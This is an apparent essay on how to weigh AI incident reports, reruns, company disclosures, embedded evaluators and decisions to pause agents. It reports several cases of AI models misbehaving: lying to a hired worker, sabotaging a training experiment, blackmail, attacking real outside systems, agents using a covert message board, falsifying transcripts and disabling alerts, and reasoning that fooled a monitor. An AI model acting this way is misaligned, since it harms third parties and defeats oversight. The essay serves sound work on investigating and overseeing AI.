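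A famous story about GPT-4 shows why this matters. The model supposedly hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The model did produce the lie, but the story is poor evidence that it could devise and carry out such a plan, though many people took it that way.

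One reply is that a single well-documented run can be enough, for example when the question is whether a model will ever sabotage a shutdown script. Palisade Research itself conceded in December 2025 that behavioural research mostly produces "existence proofs", which reveal less than Palisade would like about when and why models misbehave. Another reply is that the criticism did not apply equally to every study, since Anthropic ran its blackmail experiments with a control and reported rates.

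The criticism still seems right about claims of frequency and motive, though later work has partly addressed it. Lynch and colleagues ran one scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and gave a margin of error for each rate. In the scenario, an AI company planned a training experiment that the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did.

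Twenty runs were enough to show that Gemini's sabotage was not a fluke, but too few to rule out sabotage by the other models. A model that sabotaged one run in ten would show no sabotage in 20 runs about 12 percent of the time. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models, partly for this reason and partly because they had searched for failures and developed the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single AI judge classified all the runs, so it would help to have a second team read them.

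### What reruns can show about motive

Developers can also use reruns to investigate a past incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The company found a fourth incident in August. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

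In July Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Its evidence was their chains of thought, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Researchers had tested the explanation in the meantime. They took the transcripts of three incidents, cut each off at an important moment, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times.

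| Model | What the researchers added or changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It said so much more often, but acted much the same |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the server was on the public internet | It stopped using its original route to upload malicious software |
| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of a real company's | The share of runs in which it backed off fell from 5.5% to zero |
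| Claude Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a real, years-old business | Its rate of accessing or attacking the site barely moved, from 69% to 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | The rate fell to 23%, almost all of it only reading |

The results for Claude Mythos 5 are the most troubling. In the original incident, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. When it was about to commit to this plan, the added signs of reality led it to say the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of reruns, about the same share as without them. If the attack had depended mainly on a sincere belief that the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

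The belief still mattered, though, because the outright statement stopped the original plan. In 22 percent of those reruns, the model instead looked for a simulated place to upload the package. This fits recklessness better than an innocent mistake or a deliberate attack on a target it knew to be real. The model seems to have stopped only when it was certain, although a reasonable doubt should have been enough.

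Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise had permission to include it. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, while a notice about permission had a large effect. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might have prevented its attack. Someone who only read the two transcripts could easily have mistaken them for the same failure.

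Reruns also made the most encouraging episode less reassuring. In that episode, the internal research model appeared to show good judgement by stopping its attack on a real company after recognising the company's name. When the researchers restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of runs. If it had the same 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, regardless of what came before, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If runs that began badly tended to stay bad, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

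A rerun shows which changes in the evidence alter the behaviour, but an investigator still has to infer a motive that fits. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the incident's evidence one piece at a time, judged 79 percent of it to be from real systems, whereas the original had clearly said so about only 1 percent of its actions. This shows that the model could recognise the evidence as real, but not that it privately did so during the attack.

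Starting a rerun in the middle of a transcript also affects the result, because the model's context already contains its earlier misbehaviour. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. A developer should therefore also run the whole scenario from the beginning.

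The sixth step, a second reading, also mattered here. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated, but it flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. Whoever classifies reruns should judge the actions before reading the model's explanation of them. AI graders did most of the classification in Anthropic's own study. The company has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

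### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In one version of the blackmail experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being evaluated or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it said it was a test. Asking the question also made a difference, since at most about 30 percent of the 500 runs ended in blackmail.

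Tests can also make models look worse than they are, and Anthropic's simulated versions of the 2026 incidents may have done so. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least some part of the situation was fake. The AI system running the test was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The rates in real use could therefore be much lower, but nobody can say by how much, because the models in the original incidents had also called the real internet fake.

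A developer can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by adjusting every result in the same direction. The developer can make the test more realistic and compare runs in which the model mentions that it may be in a test with runs in which it doesn't. That comparison has limits, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

### When the behaviour does not come back

A developer may fail to reproduce a finding because it is testing a different model. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the one Anthropic released, and found that the released version schemed significantly less. Someone who tested only the released model might have concluded that a report about the early one was false. Companies also withdraw old versions, and outsiders may then have no way to check reports about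 them.

Even when a developer tests the right model, it may not see the behaviour because the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files without permission in one run out of 1,000. The chance that 500 independent runs produce no such deletions is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so a clean result is only weak evidence against the report. If the developer had thought the report 50 percent likely to be true, and the behaviour would occur at that rate if it were, it should now think the report about 38 percent likely.

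If a behaviour occurs in 0.1 percent of runs, a developer would need about 3,000 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent. As a rough rule, when a behaviour never appears in *n* runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that its rate is below 3 in *n*. DeepMind's 1,000 runs with Gemini without the behaviour are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and BlueDot's 100 with o4-mini with a rate of up to about 3 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would delete files a thousand times a day.

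Thousands of full runs can be expensive, especially if each lasts many hours. Restarting from a saved transcript costs less. Suppose a backup fails in one run out of 100, and the agent deletes files in one out of ten of those runs but never otherwise. Its overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. But if the developer restarts the agent from just after the backup fails, 50 reruns would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of missing the behaviour. The developer would still have to measure how often backups fail, since every rerun starts after a failure.

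## Judging a company's account of its own incident

Most people can't rerun a model or read its transcripts, so they have only the company's published account of its own mistake. Historians and courts facing this problem often give extra weight to *evidence against interest*, a statement that damages whoever makes it. The Bryce committee valued the German diaries for this reason. American courts admit some hearsay on the same grounds, when the statement was so damaging that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true.

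The US Supreme Court narrowed that exception in 1994, in *Williamson v. United States*. A driver caught with 19 kilograms of cocaine had confessed to transporting it and said it belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court held that the exception covered only the parts of the confession that incriminated the driver himself. The driver might have blamed someone else in the hope of a lighter sentence, and the true parts of his confession would have made the accusation more convincing.

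By the same reasoning, the German government's admission that its troops had killed civilians in 1914 was good evidence of the killings, but its excuse that civilian snipers had fired on the troops was not good evidence that they had.

Company disclosures also mix admissions with claims that help the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes an admission that the company had no obvious reason to invent. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins by Claude models, which Anthropic found only because it was assembling transcripts for METR.

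Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and reported no other case as serious. Anthropic would have liked to report this result whether or not it was true, so the claim needs more support. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which provides some support, but a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41 percent of the time.

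### Why companies admit things

Disclosing an incident can benefit a company. A company that reports that its model broke into another company embarrasses itself, but it also tells customers and investors that the model is very capable. An alarming incident can support a company's case for regulation or for restrictions on its competitors. A company may also publish because it expects the story to come out anyway and wants to tell it first.

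A reader can test each statement in a company's account by supposing that it is false and asking how making it would affect the company. A false statement that would leave the company worse off deserves extra weight, while one that would leave it better off needs the same corroboration as any other claim. It also helps to ask who outside the company could contradict the statement and whether they would want to.

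OpenAI's acknowledgement that it could have responded sooner to the Hugging Face attack does well on this test. Its statement that the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw does less well, because it makes the models look skilful and the escape harder to prevent. The statement may still be true, and the software's maker could contradict it if it were false.

A company that wants to publish its account before reporters start asking will mostly change when it publishes and what it emphasizes. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began the review that found its first three incidents, and it published the results nine days later. Reporters were likely to ask whether the same thing had happened at Anthropic, so it had a good reason to publish quickly, but no reason to invent three break-ins.

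Some disclosures give the public almost nothing to check. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which a company would want people to believe.

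Anthropic says it notified each US government agency involved, so an agency could object if the description was wrong. This is a better check than the Bryce committee's anonymous depositions allowed, since no German officer could identify the incident and reply. But an agency with a weak website may prefer to keep quiet.

Readers can better judge a company's account of its own incident when someone else publishes first. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic could then no longer choose whether to disclose the incident. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's own account, followed in October alongside an independent report. The institute also had reason to be embarrassed, because it had deliberately left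 internet access on, a practice it has since stopped. If either had minimised its own part, the other would have had a reason to correct it.

### Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

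Security specialists complained that they had too little to check. Reports of this kind usually include "indicators of compromise", such as the internet addresses and files an attacker used, so that other organisations can look for them on their own networks. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the withdrawn MIT paper on ransomware, was among those who objected. Anthropic also did not name the victims or give its evidence for blaming the Chinese state.

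The claim that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work needs the most care. It made Claude look powerful, and the story supported Anthropic's arguments for regulating AI and restricting chip sales to China. Readers also couldn't tell what Anthropic had counted as work. If it counted commands, a person who chose every target and approved every break-in might appear to have done almost nothing.

Other parts of the announcement went against Anthropic's interest. Anthropic wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. An advertisement would probably have left that out. A day later, Anthropic also corrected its statement that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

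The misuse very probably happened, since Anthropic could see the accounts and said it had notified the victims and the authorities. The claims about China's role and how little of the work people did are less certain. The Hugging Face attack has since shown that AI agents can carry out a break-in over several days, which makes the 2025 account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Withholding some of this evidence is reasonable, because victims may want privacy and publishing an attacker's addresses can warn the attacker. But Anthropic could have let an outside investigator read a random sample of the transcripts and publish a separate estimate of how much Claude had done.

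### Five questions about an inquiry

When a company brings in outsiders, readers need to know how much of the inquiry the company controlled. The table uses five questions to compare the Bryce committee with METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

| Question | Bryce committee | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scope? | The government, which limited the committee to evidence already available | OpenAI, including the dates |
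| Who selected the evidence? | The Home Office and its examiners, then the committee | OpenAI, which provided larger sets after the investigators raised gaps |
| Who could question witnesses? | The examiners; the committee questioned only them | The investigators could question OpenAI staff, but not the main model |
| Who could alter the text? | The committee, which also cut the depositions it printed | The investigators, though OpenAI could redact non-public information |
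| Who keeps the originals? | The Home Office, which lost them | OpenAI |

The Bryce committee seems to have had more freedom over its text than the METR and Redwood investigators had, but its report was less reliable, largely because the committee had so little control over its evidence. When a company can redact a report, readers should worry at least as much about evidence the investigators never saw as about the deleted sentences.

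OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026, with seven questions in scope. According to METR, the scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July.

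The investigators spent six days on site. In a private report to OpenAI, they quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They kept the right to tell readers if a redaction mattered, and said that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

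METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits for the AI analysts. The credits seem unlikely to have swayed the report in OpenAI's favour, since the investigation needed them and METR had secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August.

METR depends much more on companies' willingness to give it access again. The investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their conclusions.

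This admission is evidence against interest, because METR's reputation rests on its independence and it had nothing to gain by inventing a reason to doubt that independence. The investigators' concern about future access could easily have led them to soften an adjective or move a criticism into a footnote, but it is less likely to have changed their count of 1,200 agents on the message board, so their praise for OpenAI's openness deserves less weight than their numbers.

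### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued against calling this an independent investigation. OpenAI decided which days counted, could remove non-public information, and could decline to invite METR back. Critics also objected to the choice of AI analyst and the lack of access to the main model. Some compared these terms unfavourably with those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes without needing an airline's permission.

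The main reply is that OpenAI kept giving the investigators more access. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data, and on the last visit it gave them the transcripts they used for their main findings. A company intent on hiding the attack would probably not have invited them back.

This answers the complaint about selected evidence well, especially since the investigators tested how complete the new transcripts were. But it doesn't answer the complaint about scope. Although the investigators reached their own conclusions, OpenAI had chosen which part of the incident they examined. However many times they returned, they could not report on whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's managers had ignored warnings.

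OpenAI based its own report on the attack partly on the METR and Redwood investigation, so agreement between the two reports adds less than it seems to. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their work does not confirm OpenAI's figure of 41 Hugging Face machines, for example.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

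On paper this is a large improvement over the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under those older terms. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so there was less for it to remove.

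Deeper access can produce a report that outsiders find harder to check. The evaluators saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that might speed up other developers' work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was more useful than an unexplained gap, but readers had to trust METR much as readers in 1915 had to trust Bryce.

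Some people don't think METR has earned that trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

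Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, and few people outside this small field could do the work. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and adding a second evaluator with different social ties and funders would help more.

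Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is hard to reconcile with its naming of the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, because the two companies announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face. A rival AI company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it would bring a different perspective, though it has commercial interests of its own.

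In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes other terms.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
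|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on further requests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on unreleased models |

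METR's first assignment under the OpenAI agreement is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

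NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for inviting credible evaluators without being forced to, and thinks the company has plausibly met a separate commitment to the White House. These judgements are compatible, because OpenAI is letting outsiders see more than it used to but less than Altman promised.

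The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found an unreleased model behaving like the one behind most of the July attack, it could not tell the public. It would send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but nobody outside could judge whether the committee had acted well. Transluce promises to publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. An evaluator could publish such a list in almost any investigation, and it would show readers what access the company had refused.

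All these agreements depend on the companies' consent, but the terms for withdrawing matter too. During the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could drop out without METR telling the public. If a company were missing from a collection of reports produced on those terms, readers could not know whether it had never taken part or had withdrawn because it disliked the findings.

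It is also unclear whether METR has published its investigation of the four Claude break-ins. Its list of updates in late November 2026 did not include the investigation, but this is only weak evidence that it is unpublished, because the list also left out METR's Hugging Face report. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues cannot take its place because they worked only from Anthropic's risk report. Until METR's findings are available, the published explanation of why the Claude models attacked real systems should be treated as Anthropic's own, even though Anthropic has corrected it once.

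### Employees as witnesses

A company's employees are the people most likely to know whether its account is misleading. Readers of the Bryce report in 1915 might have been more sceptical of its stranger stories had they known that Harold Cox had threatened to resign over the evidence. An evaluator inside an AI company can talk to employees with similar objections, but may not be able to publish what they say.

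According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be repeating gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether the public hears an employee's account. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

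OpenAI announced those terms about five weeks after a dispute over its safety staff. On 9 October 2026 it said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

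The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

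Both sides have an interest in their own accounts. OpenAI is defending a decision that made it look hostile to safety research, and the researchers are defending their professional reputations. The accounts may also conflict less than they appear to. If a researcher broke a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know, the company would be right about the rule, and the researcher might still have been right to speak.

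To settle the matter, an outsider would need the policies, the messages to METR, and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety. METR could confirm what it received, but not what OpenAI's policies allowed. Without that evidence, an outsider can't conclude that OpenAI fired the three for raising concerns. But employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs might stay quiet whatever the reason was, so silence from OpenAI's staff is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

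SB 53, the California law on frontier AI, has given such employees some protection since January 2026. It covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone in the company who supervises them or can investigate the problem. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

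SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who thinks the company has understated a smaller break-in might not qualify. A separate California law protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws to the government or to a supervisor, but a misleading blog post about an incident isn't always illegal.

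The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, but it offers little to staff who work in California.

SB 53 doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures. An OpenAI researcher who believes the company is misleading its embedded evaluators therefore has clearer legal protection for telling the attorney general than for telling the evaluators themselves.

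## Acting while the facts are still unsettled

Checking an incident report can take weeks. METR's investigators needed three visits to discover that agents had falsified some of their transcripts, and Anthropic took until September to withdraw an explanation it had published in July. A developer that waited for such answers before acting could leave a dangerous agent running meanwhile.

"Verify before acting" would have been good advice for the Bryce committee. Most of the organised killings it described had ended by 30 August 1914, more than eight months before it published its report. Another month spent re-interviewing witnesses would probably have led to few additional deaths, and nobody could withdraw a false story once newspapers around the world had printed it.

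The rule works badly when the harm continues during the check. If an agent really is copying customers' files, it will copy more while engineers read its transcripts. The British officials who doubted the reports of gas chambers in 1943 faced a far worse version of this problem, because the killing continued while they waited for better evidence.

Acting on every report is also a mistake. The troops at Dinant acted on hearsay, and nobody could undo what they did. A better rule is to match the evidence to the action, requiring much less for a minor step the developer can quickly undo than for a major or permanent one.

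### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose an action costs *C* dollars whether or not a report is true, and prevents a loss of *L* dollars if it is true. If the report has probability *p* of being true, the action prevents an average loss of *p* × *L* dollars. It is worth taking when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*.

The three users' matching complaints, which may have come from one source, left a 9 percent chance that an agent had exceeded its permissions. If the violation would eventually cause $20 million of damage and pausing the agent costs $200,000, the developer should pause it when the probability of a violation exceeds 1 percent. Withdrawing the product costs $15 million, so it is justified only above 75 percent. At 9 percent, the developer should pause the agent but not withdraw the product.

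At a probability of 9 percent, the developer should pause the agent and preserve its records, but not withdraw it. Leaving the agent running would cost 1.8 million dollars on average, compared with 200,000 for the pause and 15 million for the withdrawal. The 9 percent estimate can be rough, because any probability between 1 and 75 percent leads to the same choice.

A quick check can change that choice. Suppose engineers search the network logs for a matching file transfer. They would find one 95 percent of the time if the violation happened and 5 percent of the time if it didn't.

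| Evidence so far | Probability of a violation | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Three complaints that may share a source | 9% | Pause the agent and preserve its records |
| The log search finds nothing | 0.5% | End the pause |
| The log search finds a matching transfer | 65% | Keep the agent paused and investigate further |
| A second, independent check of equal strength also finds a violation | 97% | Withdraw the agent if engineers can't fix it |

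The developer should usually pause the agent before starting the search. If the 20 million dollars of damage would build up evenly over ten days, each hour of waiting costs an average of 7,500 dollars at a probability of 9 percent. A ten-day pause that costs 200,000 dollars comes to about 830 dollars an hour. But if the search takes only ten minutes and even a brief pause would destroy customers' unfinished work, it makes sense to search first.

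### What the calculation assumes

These thresholds compare each action with doing nothing. If a pause prevented the whole loss for 200,000 dollars, nobody would choose a withdrawal costing 15 million. The calculation assumes that engineers can use the pause to find and fix the fault. If they can't, the damage will resume if the agent is restarted. The 75 percent threshold matters when the developer must then choose between restarting the agent and withdrawing it.

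A pause may also prevent only part of the loss, because it can't protect files that have already left the network. At a 9 percent probability, the pause is still worthwhile if it prevents at least $2.2 million of the $20 million in damage.

The developer must count everyone's losses, including those of its customers and strangers. Suppose it would bear only 1 million of the 20 million loss. If it considered only its own money, it would set the threshold for a pause at 20 percent and leave the agent running at 9 percent. Ignoring other people's losses is probably a more common mistake than bad arithmetic, and one good reason for regulators to take an interest.

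Average losses are also a poor guide when the worst outcome is a death or other harm that money can't repair. A developer could lower the threshold by putting a very large figure on such a loss, but it would be more honest to decide in advance that certain reports always trigger a pause.

With a 1 percent threshold, 99 of every 100 pauses at that level would be needless. Customers would start to leave, engineers would stop taking the alarms seriously, and competitors might send in false complaints to shut a product down. The developer should include these effects in *C* and look for a response narrower than a full pause.

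*Interim measures* are reversible steps that a developer takes before an investigation ends. Suspending the deletion of logs costs almost nothing, so a developer should do it for nearly any complaint it can't immediately dismiss. It can also block one agent from sending files outside one customer's network, remove a tool, or return all users to an earlier version of the model.

These measures are quick only if a company has prepared them. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it could roll back a model worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It had already rolled back the overly flattering version of GPT-4o. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the previous year. These are the companies' own descriptions, but a regulator could check them by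 asking for a demonstration.

An interim measure can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone, because whoever imposed it has a motive to defend it. Giving each measure an expiry date would help, as would letting someone who didn't order it decide whether to renew it.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop its hacking tests before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. The agents had turned a shared software library, the "package store", into a message board.

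| Date | What OpenAI staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the package store |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the store to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The store had crashed, and someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the store offline, revoked the agents' logins and blocked the known flaws |
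| 7 July | Staff had put a rebuilt store into service | The hacking tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Staff stopped the tests |

Hindsight can make this table look like a record of a company ignoring an obvious disaster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as having missed or failed to act on several warnings. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's statement. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which does not mean that an earlier response would have prevented the attack.

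On 27 June nobody could have known that the agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later, or that they would find another flaw in the package store. The technical report describes agents using exposed Hugging Face logins in late May, which looks like a warning now, but staff may have learned of it only during the later investigation. Agents in a hacking test are also supposed to probe computers, so the responders had an innocent explanation for some of what they saw, and an alert about probing was weaker evidence than it would have been elsewhere.

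But the responders had already learned that the agents were using the store to move through OpenAI's network, which was not part of the test. They knew the test involved hacking, and OpenAI had chosen to run it without its usual safeguards. Another team had seen agents reach the internet a month earlier, though the on-call staff may not have heard about it. Stopping one test would probably have wasted some computing time and delayed research. Even without predicting the Hugging Face attack, the staff could have seen that a small chance of a break-in somewhere mattered more than that. Given what OpenAI as a company knew that day, letting the test continue looks like a mistake.

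OpenAI's main problem seems to have been that different people held different parts of the evidence. The responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI reports that when staff repaired the package store on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the episode as a software flaw, fixed it and reported it to the software's maker. Someone who had considered the May sighting, the June alert and the July crash together might have asked why the agents kept looking for a way out.

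This also makes it doubtful that a brief pause in June would have been enough. In July OpenAI paused, blocked the known routes to the internet and restarted, but the agents got back online just after midnight UTC on 8 July. A June pause that led only to the same repairs might have delayed the attack by a few days. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to use the pause to study the agents' behaviour as well as the software.

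### A warning can also be a check

OpenAI's response on 20 July shows why a developer should often contact a possible victim before it is certain of the facts. OpenAI had already written to Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace them.

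Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those logins while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its investigation. Both companies now saw that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had sent its warning on incomplete evidence, and the reply supplied some of what was missing.

OpenAI then strengthened its measures over several days. It stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models involved. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model. Staff found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July, so the earlier report of a full shutdown was wrong.

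OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. The 30-minute rule is sensible for internal tests, where a pause does little harm and no customers depend on the system. It would be harder to justify for a service that a hospital was using. The rule also depends on somebody receiving the alert, which might not happen if an agent has switched off the alerts, as one did in October.

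OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack, so catching it again is an easier test than catching a new one.

### What the law requires, and when

Reporting an incident to a regulator is another action for which a developer needs some level of proof, and lawmakers have chosen different ones.

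The EU's AI Act creates two separate duties to report serious incidents, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", whose developers must report to the Commission's AI Office.

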